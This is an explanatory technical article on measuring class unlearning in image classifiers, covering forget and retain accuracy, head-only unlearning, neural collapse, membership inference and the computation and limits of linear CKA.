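# Measuring whether a neural network has forgotten a class: accuracy, linear CKA and class-distance indices

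## Class unlearning and the three models that are compared

Machine unlearning means removing the effect of chosen training data from a machine-learning model after it has been trained. In class unlearning, the chosen data cover one or more whole categories. For example, an image classifier trained to recognize ten kinds of object should end up behaving as if it had been trained on only nine. Cao and Yang introduced the word "unlearning" in 2015. According to *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026), most of the early work was motivated by privacy law, above all the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. A person may invoke that right after a company has already trained a model on their data, and deleting the files then does not change the model. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji,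 Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) lists other reasons to unlearn, including out-of-date, poisoned or wrongly labeled examples and data that carry harmful biases.

Researchers can't tell whether a network has forgotten a class by inspecting its weights, so they rely on indirect measures. The most common is accuracy, measured separately on the deleted class and on the remaining classes. Newer measures are computed from the network's internal features. Linear CKA (centered kernel alignment) measures how similarly two networks arrange the same images, class-distance indices measure how far apart the classes lie, and the Information Difference Index (IDI) estimates how much information about the deleted class the features still carry. Interpreting any of these numbers requires some idea of what a correct result would look like, and researchers agree on that less than their shared vocabulary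 suggests.

### A network that must forget airplanes

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. A classifier for it takes an image and returns a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is its answer. Suppose the classifier has to forget airplane, which is also the class that *Graph Propagated Projection Unlearning* (2026) removes.

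Such a network has two parts. The encoder is nearly all of it: a long stack of layers that turns the pixels into a list of numbers, 512 of them in ResNet-18, the network that most of these experiments use. Those numbers are the penultimate features, so named because only the final step comes after them. That step is the head, which turns the features into class scores. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, write the whole classifier as

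f(x) = W φ(x) + b

where φ(x) is the feature vector of image x, W is a table of weights with one row per class, and b is a list of offsets. To get the airplane score, the head multiplies the airplane row by the feature vector entry by entry, sums the products and adds the airplane offset. Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, use "head" a little more loosely, for the last one to three linear layers.

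The encoder maps each image to a point in a 512-dimensional space. Training moves the airplanes into one region and the ships into another, and the head separates the regions with flat boundaries. A model can lose the airplane class because the encoder stops grouping airplanes together or because the head stops labeling the region they still occupy as "airplane", and accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

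### Forget set, retain set and reference model

The forget set is all the training images of the class to be forgotten, here 5,000 airplanes. The retain set is the 45,000 training images of the other nine classes. The test images, which no network trains on, are split the same way. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (Kim, Cha and Kim, 2025) and *Erase at the Core* (2026) both define forget and retain sets for the test images as well as the training images, so it helps to check which images a reported accuracy refers to.

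Some unlearning research instead deletes scattered individual examples, say 500 of the 5,000 airplanes. That is a different problem because the network can still learn what an airplane looks like from the other 4,500, whereas class unlearning leaves no examples of the class. The number of classes removed varies widely between studies. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) removes a single class, while Kim and colleagues remove 100 to 300 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet-1K, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs.

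Three models come out of this set-up:

- The original model is the network after training on all ten classes.
- The unlearned model is the original model after an unlearning method has changed it.
- The retrained model is a fresh network that starts from random weights and trains on the retain set only.

Jeon and colleagues also require the original and retrained models to share the same training recipe and differ only in their data. Otherwise, a gap between them might come from a different learning rate, for example, rather than from the airplane data.

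The retrained model is the usual standard of comparison because its innocence needs no measuring. No airplane ever influenced its weights, so whatever it can do with an airplane it owes to the other nine classes. An unlearning method succeeds, on this view, if nobody could tell its product from a retrained model. Triantafillou and colleagues give the formal version, which Neel and colleagues proposed in 2021 and which borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation can reveal about any one record. Let A be the training procedure, D the full data, S the forget set and U the unlearning method. Then for every set R of possible weight settings, both of these must hold:

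Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] + δ

With ε and δ at zero, retraining and unlearning would produce any given kind of network equally often, and small positive values allow small differences. The definition uses probabilities because training is random. Two runs on identical data start from different weights, take the images in a different order and produce different networks. Strictly speaking, the standard is therefore a distribution of retrained models, and *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) defines its reference that way.

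Kurmanji and colleagues summarise criticisms of this standard. Thudi and colleagues proved that training on two datasets with no examples in common can produce arbitrarily similar weights, so matching a retrained model's weights does not prove that the data's influence is gone. Goel and colleagues pointed out that retraining with other settings may produce a different distribution of models, so failing to match one particular retrained model does not prove that unlearning failed. Thudi's result concerns weights, which few of the measures here compare directly. Goel's objection is harder to dismiss because features also change from one training run to the next.

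### Why approximate methods exist

Retraining gives the right answer by construction, but it is slow. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, Jeon and colleagues needed 154.56 minutes to retrain, against roughly 1.5 to 6.4 minutes for the approximate methods they tried. For 100 random ImageNet classes and the larger ResNet-50, Kim and colleagues report 4,666.7 minutes of retraining, more than three days. Methods that use only the forget set took about 25 to 34 minutes, and those that also use the retain set, to protect the kept classes, mostly took between 330 and 914. A service that receives deletion requests every week would have to retrain each time.

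Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in a survey titled *Machine Unlearning*, divide the responses to this problem into two camps. Exact unlearning still retrains but finds ways to speed it up. Approximate unlearning skips retraining and alters the original model's weights directly, and it is here that measurement becomes a problem, because most of these methods come without a guarantee. A handful of names recur:

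- Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on the forget set, changing the weights so that the error on airplanes rises.
- Random labelling trains the network on the airplane images with wrong labels drawn at random from the other classes.
- SalUn (saliency unlearning) confines that kind of update to the weights that matter most for the forget set.
- Pseudo-labelling gives each airplane the label that the original model ranks highest once "airplane" is out of the running, and trains on that.
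- SCRUB, from Kurmanji and colleagues, trains a copy of the original model to reproduce the original's output probabilities on the retain set and to move away from them on the forget set.
- DUCK shifts the feature vector of each airplane toward the nearest centre of a wrong class.
- Contrastive unlearning uses a loss on pairs of feature vectors, pulling some together and pushing others apart, to detach the airplanes from the kept classes.
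- COLA (collapse and align), from Jeon and colleagues, first tightens the clusters of the nine kept classes until the airplanes fall into them, then trains encoder and head together on the retain set.

Gradient ascent, random labelling, SalUn, pseudo-labelling and SCRUB all define their targets on the network's output, so in principle changing the head alone could largely meet them. DUCK, contrastive unlearning and COLA act on the features. Random labelling spreads the airplane images over the other nine classes regardless of appearance, whereas pseudo-labelling assigns each image to the class it most resembles, perhaps ship or bird. Pseudo-labelling is probably closer to how a retrained network treats a kind of object missing from its training data.

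### Matching retraining, or making the class unrecognisable

So far, the goal of unlearning has been to match retraining. Much of the literature instead uses "unlearning" to mean making the class impossible to recognise.

Kurmanji and colleagues recognized early that what counts as forgetting depends on its purpose. Removing a bias requires the highest possible error on the forget set, since the model should never again produce those labels. For privacy, the error should be only as high as a retrained model's. If it is higher, an attacker who runs a membership inference attack, which tests whether a given example was in the training data, may notice that the model does suspiciously badly on one example and conclude that someone had it deleted. SCRUB by itself drives the error as high as it can. Kurmanji and colleagues therefore added a "rewind" step for privacy uses, which saves a copy of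 the network after every pass and goes back to the one whose error on the forget set is closest to a reference level. This level is the finished network's error on held-out examples of the same kind.

In *ESC*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view. They argue that a person who asks for removal judges the model by what it can still do, and will not consider the knowledge gone if the model goes on using it, even if that ability now rests entirely on the remaining data. Their alternative, knowledge deletion, extends to the features, from which someone could otherwise extract the class again. In *Forgotten but Recognizable*, Cai, Kim and Joo (2026) turn this into a definition based on linear probes. A linear probe is a new linear classifier trained on the frozen features with labels for all the classes, including the forgotten ones. The forgotten classes are unrecognisable if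 every such probe classifies at most some small share of their test images correctly. Under a stricter condition, no detector can do appreciably better than chance at telling whether a feature vector came from a forgotten class. Their example is a face service that deletes a person on request but continues to release face features to its customers. A customer with a few photographs of that person could train a classifier to recognise them again.

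When a whole class is to be forgotten, matching a retrained model and maximizing error on the forgotten class lead to the same forget accuracy. A CIFAR-10 network retrained without airplanes never learns to answer "airplane", and Gao and colleagues measured its forget accuracy at 0%, the lowest possible value.

A network retrained without airplanes still develops features that work on them. To tell ships from trucks and birds from frogs, it has to develop features for outlines, textures and backgrounds, and with these its encoder gives different airplanes similar feature vectors. Gao and colleagues found that a linear probe on the retrained network's features recovered 77.35% of the forgotten class. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, Cai and colleagues recovered 75.50% from a retrained network but only 4.61% from one with random weights, so most of the separation comes from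 training on the other classes.

A method therefore cannot match retraining perfectly and also achieve knowledge deletion, which would make its features unlike any retrained model's. ERASE, the method that Cai and colleagues propose, leaves the network's weights unchanged and edits the features it outputs, moving those of the forgotten class onto those of the kept classes. With one CIFAR-100 class forgotten, new probes on the edited features correctly classified 0% of that class's images and 78.57% of the others. This is close to the best possible result for knowledge deletion. ERASE was not designed to imitate retraining, and it does so poorly.

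Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish "untraining", which removes the influence of the specific examples in the forget set, from "unlearning", which removes the whole concept those examples illustrate, including examples of it that are not in the set. They point out that the two are the same when the forget set already holds every example of the concept. Class unlearning as defined here is such a case. Both notions take a retrained model as their reference, and neither requires the class to be unrecognisable.

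The right goal depends on the complaint. Retraining fully answers someone who objects that a company trained on their photographs, but it may change little for someone who objects that the system can pick them out of a crowd. Lee and colleagues doubt that the retrained model is a suitable benchmark in general, but even they keep it as the reference for membership inference.

### Under-forgetting and over-forgetting

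Under-forgetting and over-forgetting are defined here relative to the retrained model. An unlearned model under-forgets if it keeps more information about the deleted class than retraining would have left. It over-forgets if it loses more information than retraining would have removed. Its features may carry less information about airplanes, the deleted class, than a retrained encoder's do, or the kept classes may be damaged, so that ships and trucks become harder to tell apart. Jeon and colleagues use "over-unlearning" for excess removal of information about the forget set. For Gao and colleagues and Kim and colleagues, over-forgetting means the harm that extra training terms on the kept classes are meant to limit.

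A network can make both errors at once, for example by leaving airplanes easy to separate while making ships hard to tell from trucks. Retrained models also vary, so a small difference from any one of them may be neither kind of error.

The first kind of over-forgetting cannot occur when the goal is knowledge deletion. Less information about the class is then always better, and only harm to the kept classes or to other uses of the features counts against a method. If a probe finds 0% of the airplanes, that is a perfect result for knowledge deletion, but it is 77 points too low if the goal is to match the retrained network that Gao and colleagues measured.

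## What accuracy on the forget and retain sets shows, and what it misses

Studies of class unlearning usually report accuracy first, whatever their goal. Accuracy is the share of images for which the network gives the correct class its highest score. Forget accuracy is that share among images of the deleted class, and retain accuracy is the share among images of the kept classes. Researchers can compute both on training images and on test images, which gives four numbers. Forget accuracy on training images covers the images that someone wanted removed, while forget accuracy on test images shows whether the network still recognises other images of that class. Jeon and colleagues instead report "unlearning accuracy", which is one minus forget accuracy, so their 100% means a forget accuracy of zero.

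A retrained model sets the target for each number: zero for both forget accuracies, and for the retain accuracies whatever ordinary training achieves on the remaining classes. Kim and colleagues combine the four distances from that target into one score, AGL, short for "average gap of logit-based metrics" (a logit is a class score before it becomes a probability):

AGL = (1 − g₁) × (1 − g₂) × (1 − g₃) × (1 − g₄)

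Here g₁ and g₂ are the absolute differences in accuracy between the unlearned and retrained models on the forget set and the retain set, and g₃ and g₄ are the same differences on test images of the forgotten class and the kept classes. The paper's printed formula uses the forgotten-class test images twice and omits the kept-class ones, evidently by mistake. For gradient ascent, the version above gives 0.985 × 0.354 × 0.985 × 0.357 = 0.12, which matches the published score, while the printed formula would give 0.34.

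Some of their results for 100 random ImageNet classes and a ResNet-50 follow, in per cent except for AGL.

| Model | Forget, training | Retain, training | Forget, test | Retain, test | AGL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2 | 80.1 | 76.1 | 76.5 | – |
| Retrained | 0.0 | 76.0 | 0.0 | 75.6 | 1.00 |
| DUCK | 0.9 | 74.6 | 0.9 | 74.5 | 0.96 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 1.0 | 79.5 | 1.0 | 76.9 | 0.94 |
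| SCRUB | 1.1 | 67.3 | 1.1 | 65.7 | 0.80 |
| SalUn | 10.4 | 19.7 | 9.3 | 19.1 | 0.15 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 | 11.3 | 0.12 |

Despite its name, AGL is a product, so one low factor makes the whole score low. It also penalises a method for doing better than retraining. Pseudo-labelling loses 3.5 points on the retain set because its accuracy there is higher than the retrained model's. The four accuracies are more informative than their product, because a low score does not show what went wrong. By the same formula, the original model would get about 0.05 because it still recognises the forgotten classes, while gradient ascent gets 0.12 because it recognises almost nothing.

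### Zero forget accuracy with an unchanged encoder

If one number in the head of the CIFAR-10 network that has to forget airplanes, the airplane offset, is set to minus infinity, the network can no longer label any image an airplane, and forget accuracy is exactly zero on any set of airplane images. Suppose a photograph of an airliner used to score 9 for airplane, 6 for ship and 5 for bird, with the other seven classes far below. The softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by their sum, turned these into probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. After the change, the probabilities are zero for airplane, 0.731 for ship and 0.269 for bird, so the network labels the photograph a ship.

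Lowering the airplane score cannot reduce retain accuracy. If the network already classified a ship correctly, "ship" had the highest score and still does. If it mistook a ship for an airplane, it now gives its second choice, which may be right. All 512 features of every airplane are unchanged, and anyone with access to the weights can undo the forgetting by restoring the offset.

In Kim and colleagues' ImageNet network, setting the output scores of the 100 forgotten classes to minus infinity would bring both forget accuracies to zero and leave the retain accuracies at the original model's level or slightly above. Their score, the AGL, would be about 0.95, or a little less if the retain accuracies rose. This edit, which involves no training, would be level with the best methods in the table.

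Jeon and colleagues built a method called head distillation, which uses nearly the same trick, to find out whether the usual tests would expose it. The method starts from the original network, freezes the encoder and trains only the head. The target for each training image is the original network's output with the deleted class's score set to minus infinity. Training brings the head's output closer to that target by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

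On CIFAR-10, head distillation took 6.2 seconds, while the five methods it was compared with took between 177 and 386 seconds. Those five were fine-tuning on the retain set, gradient ascent, random labelling, SalUn and ℓ1-sparse unlearning, which drives many of the weights to zero. All six methods brought forget accuracy to zero or within 0.1 points of it. After head distillation, test accuracy differed from the retrained model's by 0.42 points.

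Jeon and colleagues also ran two finer tests of the outputs. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares the probabilities that the unlearned and retrained models give to the same images, and is zero if they agree. Head distillation had the second-lowest divergence at 0.519, after ℓ1-sparse at 0.469, while the other four methods ranged from 0.574 to 0.788. On membership inference, head distillation was closest to the retrained model, with a gap of 8.59 points, compared with 9.08 for ℓ1-sparse and more than 10 for the rest.

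None of these scores is good in absolute terms. The retrained model scored 10.64 on the membership test, so even the smallest gap, 8.59, is large. Jeon and colleagues also tested methods outside this group of six, and some came much closer to the retrained model. COLA's gap was 2.00 points, and the gap for CF-10, which fine-tunes only the last ten layers on the retain set, was 0.97. Head distillation is therefore not the best method even by output measures. Still, the five well-known methods that could change layers throughout the network mostly produced outputs less like the retrained model's than head distillation did, even though head distillation left every airplane's features unchanged.

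### Why changing the head is enough

Gao and colleagues explain this with neural collapse, a pattern Papyan and colleagues described in 2020. It appears in classifiers trained until they make almost no errors on their training data. The feature vectors of each class cluster tightly around their mean. Relative to the centre of all the classes, the ten means have equal length and point as far apart as ten directions can, with a cosine of −1/9 between any two. Each row of the head points along the mean of its own class, so the network in effect assigns an image to the class with the nearest mean.

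Now suppose that the encoder, and with it the class means, stays fixed during unlearning. The method is NegGrad+, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. Write μ for a class mean, k for the forgotten class and i for any kept class. Gao and colleagues prove that the resulting head has the rows

wₖ = −(1 − γ) μₖ

wᵢ ∝ α μᵢ + β μₖ

with α, β and γ all between 0 and 1. The airplane row has turned round and points directly away from the airplanes, and the kept rows lean towards them. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, for instance, an airplane's features have a cosine of −1 with the airplane row and 0 with each of the other nine. If the network picks the class with the highest cosine, it never picks airplane. A ship's features have a cosine of 0.99 with the ship row, 0.11 with the airplane row and −0.12 with the rest, so the network still classifies ships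 correctly.

Real networks only approximate neural collapse, so Gao and colleagues also ran each method on all the layers and on the head alone. With one CIFAR-10 class removed, NegGrad+, random labelling, SalUn and SCRUB all reached zero forget accuracy in both settings, and the head-only versions had retain accuracies 0.2 to 1.8 points higher. After plain fine-tuning on the retain set, the full version still classified 47.67% of the forgotten class correctly, while the head-only version classified none of it correctly.

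On CIFAR-100, the head-only versions matched the full versions less consistently. With one class removed, head-only SCRUB still classified 5.00% of that class's images correctly, compared with 0.20% for the full version. With ten classes removed, head-only NegGrad+ had a retain accuracy of 66.85%, about four points below the full version. For most methods, though, retraining only the head satisfied both accuracy measures while leaving the original encoder unchanged.

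This doesn't prove that methods with access to every layer leave the encoder alone. The evidence for that comes from measuring the features. Linear probes recovered the class from most of Gao and colleagues' fully unlearned networks. On ImageNet, Kim and colleagues found similar features and only small differences in AGL between tuning all layers and tuning only the last one. They suspect that training takes a shortcut, because changing the head is much easier than reorganising the encoder, and once the outputs are right, the training objective no longer drives further changes.

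Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022) gave an earlier warning about head-only methods in *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*. Before training a network, they swapped the labels of some images between two classes so that it learned to confuse the two classes, then used unlearning methods to make it forget the mislabelled images. Changing only the last layer removed a small fraction of the information about those images. Their test counts errors in the network's answers, so output tests can expose head-only forgetting if the experimenter prepares the training data in advance.

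### Identical outputs with different features

Head distillation does not reproduce a retrained model's outputs exactly. *Erased, but Not Gone* includes a short proof that even an exact match would not show that the network has forgotten the class.

Take a retrained network whose head is a table W with 10 rows and 512 columns. Ten equations cannot determine 512 unknowns, so there are vectors z other than zero for which Wz = 0. They fill a space of at least 502 dimensions. Now construct a second network with the same head and an encoder that adds z to the features of every airplane in the training data and leaves all other images alone. If h is an airplane's feature vector in the retrained network, its scores in the second network are

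W(h + z) = Wh + Wz = Wh

The two networks give identical scores for every training image, but their airplane features differ by a shift z. Projecting the features onto any direction not perpendicular to z reveals the shift. If z is long enough, a single flat boundary separates all the airplanes from everything else, even though the outputs are still those of a network that never trained on an airplane.

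The theorem is modest, as the paper acknowledges. It shows that such a network can exist, not that any unlearning method produces one, and an encoder that moves only the airplanes must first distinguish them from other images. But it rules out an inference that much of the literature relies on, because even an exact match in outputs cannot establish that the features match.

### A target at the bottom of the scale

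When unlearning removes scattered individual examples, a model retrained without them still classifies most of them correctly, so excessive forgetting shows up as forget-set accuracy below the retrained model's. When unlearning removes a whole class, the retrained model's accuracy on that class is already zero, so a method that removes far more than retraining would gets the same score as one that removes the same amount.

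In Jeon and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, two unlearning methods had almost the same forget accuracy but left very different amounts of information about the class in the encoder. SalUn's forget accuracy was 0.01%. EU-10, which resets the last ten layers to random weights and retrains them on the retain set, had 0.00%. On the Information Difference Index, where the retrained model scores 0 and the original 1, SalUn scored 0.936 and EU-10 scored −0.349. SalUn's encoder had kept nearly all the information about the class that the original has beyond the retrained model, while EU-10's had lost more than retraining removes.

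The retain set has the opposite problem, because networks fit CIFAR-10 almost perfectly. All twelve methods in that comparison scored between 99.06% and 100% on the training images of the kept classes. Test accuracy leaves more room for differences, but the methods still span less than three points.

A forget accuracy of zero means that the network never gives images of the forgotten class their correct label, but it doesn't show that the network has no information about the class. A network that guessed at random among ten classes would still label about a tenth of the airplanes correctly. Goel and colleagues point out that an untrained network with random weights contains no information about the forget set, yet fails any test that requires outputs like a retrained model's.

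### Traces in the other scores

Accuracy depends only on which class scores highest, so it doesn't measure the remaining scores. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, examined how networks retrained without a class classify images of that class. The errors follow a pattern. For example, a CIFAR-10 network retrained without automobiles labels most automobile images "truck".

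From this they built a test called a class membership inference attack. For a kept class such as truck, they train a small classifier to separate test images of trucks from those of the other kept classes, using only the network's truck score. Then they apply it to test images of the deleted class and count how many pass as trucks. They repeat this for every kept class on three retrained networks to find the nearest neighbour, the kept class that images of the deleted class most often pass for. Finally, they run the same test on an unlearned network, with a classifier trained on that network's own scores. If the unlearned network's pass rate differs greatly from that of the retrained networks, an observer can tell that it was once trained on the deleted class.

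When automobiles were the class removed from a ResNet-18, the retrained networks classified 90.10% of them as trucks. The figure was 35.18% after random labelling, 9.74% after SCRUB and 6.51% after SalUn. Averaged over all ten CIFAR-10 classes, the figures were 95.27% for the retrained networks, 10.24% for SCRUB and 9.62% for SalUn, although all three had a forget accuracy of zero. The training targets probably explain much of this difference. Random labels, which SalUn also uses, do not favour truck. SCRUB pushes the outputs away from those of the original model, in which truck was presumably a frequent second choice.

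These experiments also cast doubt on head distillation's assumption that the original model's output with one class masked closely resembles a retrained model's. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues fine-tuned a network to match that masked output. Forget accuracy was zero and retain accuracy 94.35%, but only 47.2% of the deleted images passed for the neighbouring class. Masking a class scales up all the other probabilities in proportion, whereas a retrained network gives the most similar class a much larger share.

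Their own method, tilted reweighting or TREW, corrects for this. If p̃(y) is the masked probability of a kept class y, the new target is

q(y) ∝ p̃(y) · exp(β · s_y)

where s_y measures how similar the head's weights for class y are to its weights for the deleted class, and β sets the strength of the correction. Raising β from 0 to 10 increased the pass rate from 47.2% to 82.1%, with almost no loss of retain accuracy. At β = 20 it reached 98.6%, but retain accuracy dropped to 77.67%. In the main comparison, averaged over the ten classes, TREW with β = 10 scored 95.82%, almost the same as the retrained networks.

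An unlearned network can match a retrained one on one score and still be distinguishable by a stronger attack. U-LiRA is trained on examples of unlearned and retrained networks to tell their outputs apart. It was right 71.12% of the time for TREW, 71.91% for SCRUB and 97.50% for SalUn, compared with 50% for guessing. The attack used only three networks of each kind, so small differences between methods mean little, but SalUn's outputs are clearly distinguishable from those of retrained networks.

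Leakage of this sort shows that a model fails to match a retrained one, but it does not measure how much the encoder still contains about the forgotten class. TREW, like SCRUB and random labelling, sets its target on the model's outputs. Two-dimensional plots of TREW's features show automobiles mixing with trucks, as they do after retraining, though such plots are only a rough guide to the 512-dimensional features.

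### Membership inference on a whole class

Ordinary membership inference tests whether a single example was in the training data. In their version, Jeon and colleagues train a predictor to tell training images from test images of the kept classes by how uncertain the network's outputs are. They then apply it to the forget set and count the images it labels as training data. This makes sense for a single deleted photograph, because an unusually confident output suggests that the network was trained on it.

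When a whole class such as airplanes is removed, a retrained network may be uncertain about any airplane image because it has no such class. The predictor used in a membership inference attack learned only from the kept classes, so it has no sound basis for judging these images. Goel and colleagues add that such attacks detect memorised examples, not the general properties a network has learned from them. Gao and colleagues leave membership inference out of their study of class forgetting as irrelevant, and Kim and colleagues also doubt that it suits the task.

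For a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 that never trained on the forgotten class, membership-inference attacks labelled 10.64% of the forget set as training data in Jeon and colleagues' study, 26.3% in *Erased, but Not Gone*, and none in Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues' study. The correct figure is zero in all three, so the differences must come from the attacks, the training recipes or the choice of class. Some papers report the share labelled as *not* training data, for which the correct figure is 100%.

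### What accuracy is good for

Measuring accuracy requires only a network's answers, so an outside auditor can do it through the same interface as a customer, without seeing weights or features. Even *Erased, but Not Gone* accepts that output measures are useful in that situation. Accuracy also describes what users experience. If someone wants a photo service to stop labelling pictures with their name, a forget accuracy of zero on new pictures meets that request.

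A high forget accuracy is also conclusive, unlike a low one. Gao and colleagues tested a method based on singular value decomposition, which tries to remove the directions in feature space that distinguish the forgotten classes. When the method was used to forget three CIFAR-10 classes, the network still recognised 57.43% of their images. This is enough to show that the method failed in this test, without analysing the features.

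Retain accuracy reveals severe damage to the kept classes. Gradient ascent brought accuracy on the 100 forgotten ImageNet classes down to 1.5%, but it also reduced accuracy on the other 900 from 80.1% to 11.4%. *Erased, but Not Gone* reports a forget accuracy of zero and a retain accuracy of 27.55% for UNSIR on CIFAR-10. UNSIR trains the network on noise designed to maximise its error on the forgotten class, then repairs it with images of the kept classes. Gao and colleagues ran it on the same dataset and architecture and got a retain accuracy of 91.84%, so the difference probably came from the settings. Milder harm to the features of the kept classes can leave retain accuracy almost unchanged.

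## How linear CKA is computed and what it cannot see

To find changes that accuracy misses, researchers compare the features of two networks. Linear CKA does this by comparing how each network relates images to one another. If one network places two airliners close together and a biplane far from both, CKA is higher when the other network does the same. It does not compare features one by one, because feature 17 in one network has no particular connection with feature 17 in another that started from different random weights. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed linear CKA for comparing neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) lists it among the most widely used measures for that purpose.

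### The calculation

Both networks process the same n images in the same order. The first network's feature vectors become the rows of a table X, and the second network's become the rows of a table Y. With the penultimate features of ResNet-18, each table has 512 columns, though CKA also works for networks of different widths. There are three steps:

1. Centre each column of X and Y by subtracting its average over the n images.
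2. Compute XᵀY, a table of 512 × 512 numbers. Each entry multiplies one feature of the first network by one feature of the second, image by image, and adds up the products. The entry is far from zero when the two features rise and fall together.
3. Square the entries of XᵀY, add them up, and divide by the norm of XᵀX times the norm of YᵀY.

The norm here is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. In symbols:

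CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The result lies between 0 and 1. An identity that Kornblith and colleagues use shows why it concerns relations between images:

‖XᵀY‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ (xᵢ · xⱼ)(yᵢ · yⱼ)

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the centred feature vectors of image i in the two networks. The dot product xᵢ · xⱼ is large when the first network gives images i and j similar features. Each network's dot products for all pairs of the n images form an n × n table, called its kernel matrix. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, with each treated as a single vector.

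The numerator of linear CKA is, up to a constant, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a statistic for testing whether two sets of variables are independent. Kornblith and colleagues point out that HSIC does not estimate mutual information. CKA is therefore a different kind of quantity from the Information Difference Index, even though both are computed from the same features.

A small example makes the arithmetic visible. Take four images and two features. The first network gives the images the vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The second network agrees on the first feature but has lost the second, so its vectors are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 0). Every column already averages zero. XᵀX has 2 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while YᵀY and XᵀY each have a single 2 and three zeros. Therefore

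CKA = 4 / (√8 × 2) = 0.71

The second network has lost half of the variance and no longer distinguishes the third image from the fourth. The CKA score of 0.71 should therefore not be read as the percentage of the representation that was retained.

Adding the vector (3, 0) to every row of X gives (4, 0), (2, 0), (3, 1) and (3, −1). Centring removes this shift, so the CKA between the shifted table and X is 1.

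The unlearning papers *POUR* (Le, Peng and colleagues, 2025) and *Erased, but Not Gone* print the formula without centring. Without it, comparing X with its shifted copy gives 0.07 instead of 1. Omitting centring can also raise the score. If both X and Y in the example above are shifted by (3, 0), the uncentred formula gives 0.999 instead of 0.71, because the large shared average dominates the result. ResNet features are averages of non-negative numbers, so they have a shared positive average, and skipping the centring would tend to push scores towards 1. Le and colleagues assume centred features in a later proposition, so the omission may be only in the printed formula.

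The standard formula has a square root in the denominator, but Kim and colleagues print squared terms there. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), an earlier study of how networks lose old tasks while learning new ones, does the same. With the 2020 paper's version, table X would score 8 / (8 × 8) = 0.125 when compared with itself, and doubling one network's features would change the result. Kim and colleagues treat 1.0 as the ideal value, so their code presumably uses the standard formula, and reimplementations should too.

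### Rotation and scaling

Rotating or reflecting all the feature vectors of one network together does not change CKA. Rotating X by a matrix U turns XᵀY into UᵀXᵀY, which has the same norm, and leaves the norm of XᵀX unchanged. Multiplying all the features of one network by the same number also has no effect. For example, doubling X multiplies both the numerator and the ‖XᵀX‖ in the denominator by four.

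Comparing independently trained networks requires this tolerance of rotations and reflections. Shuffling a network's 512 features, along with the matching columns of the head, produces exactly the same classifier, and a shuffle is a special case of a rotation or reflection. Kornblith and colleagues also argue that when the random starting weights favour no direction, training with a fixed rotation of the activations produces the same range of networks as training without it. Two retrained models may therefore differ by a rotation that has nothing to do with the data. Le and colleagues give this robustness as their reason for using CKA in unlearning. It matters mainly for comparisons with a retrained model, because an unlearned model starts from the original model's weights and so at least begins with the same coordinates as the original.

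CKA changes when a transformation stretches some directions more than others. Kornblith and colleagues chose this deliberately. They proved that an index unaffected by every invertible linear transformation gives the same score to all full-rank feature tables when there are at least as many features as images. They also observed that the highest-variance directions are similar across training runs, so their relative sizes carry information that an index should keep.

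The main evidence for CKA in "Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" was a matching test. The test used ten copies of a ten-layer network, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random weights. For each layer of one copy, it looked for the most similar layer in another. Linear CKA picked the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and 15.1% for the best of the methods based on canonical correlation, an older statistical technique. This is strong evidence that CKA can recognise the same layer across training runs, but much weaker evidence that it can detect one missing class, since the layers of a network probably differ from each other far more than a layer trained on ten classes differs from one trained on nine.

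### When the forget set is a single class

Suppose that all n images are airplanes, and that an unlearning method shifts their feature vectors by the same vector, as in the example above. Suppose also that this shift moves them from their own region onto the ships. CKA between the original and unlearned features is still 1, even though the encoder has merged airplanes with ships.

When the forget set contains a single class, such as airplanes, CKA measures only how the airplanes lie relative to one another, for instance whether biplanes are still near other biplanes. It does not measure where the class as a whole has moved. Le and colleagues and *Erased, but Not Gone* both report CKA on such a set.

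POUR-P, the simplest version of the method that Le and colleagues propose, removes from every feature vector the component along the airplane row of the head. Under neural collapse, that row points along the airplanes' mean, so the edit moves the average airplane to the centre of all the classes. This is a drastic change for the class, but CKA between the original and edited features, computed with centring on airplanes alone, can detect only the loss of scatter along one direction out of 512.

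Neural collapse causes a second difficulty because it leaves very little variance within each class. CKA divides by the variance of the chosen images, so when they all come from one class, small differences between them can move the score across its full range from 0 to 1. A low score on airplanes may therefore mean that minor differences among airplanes have changed, while the class remains as easy to recognise as before. If the variance within the class falls to zero, the numerator and denominator are both zero and the score is undefined.

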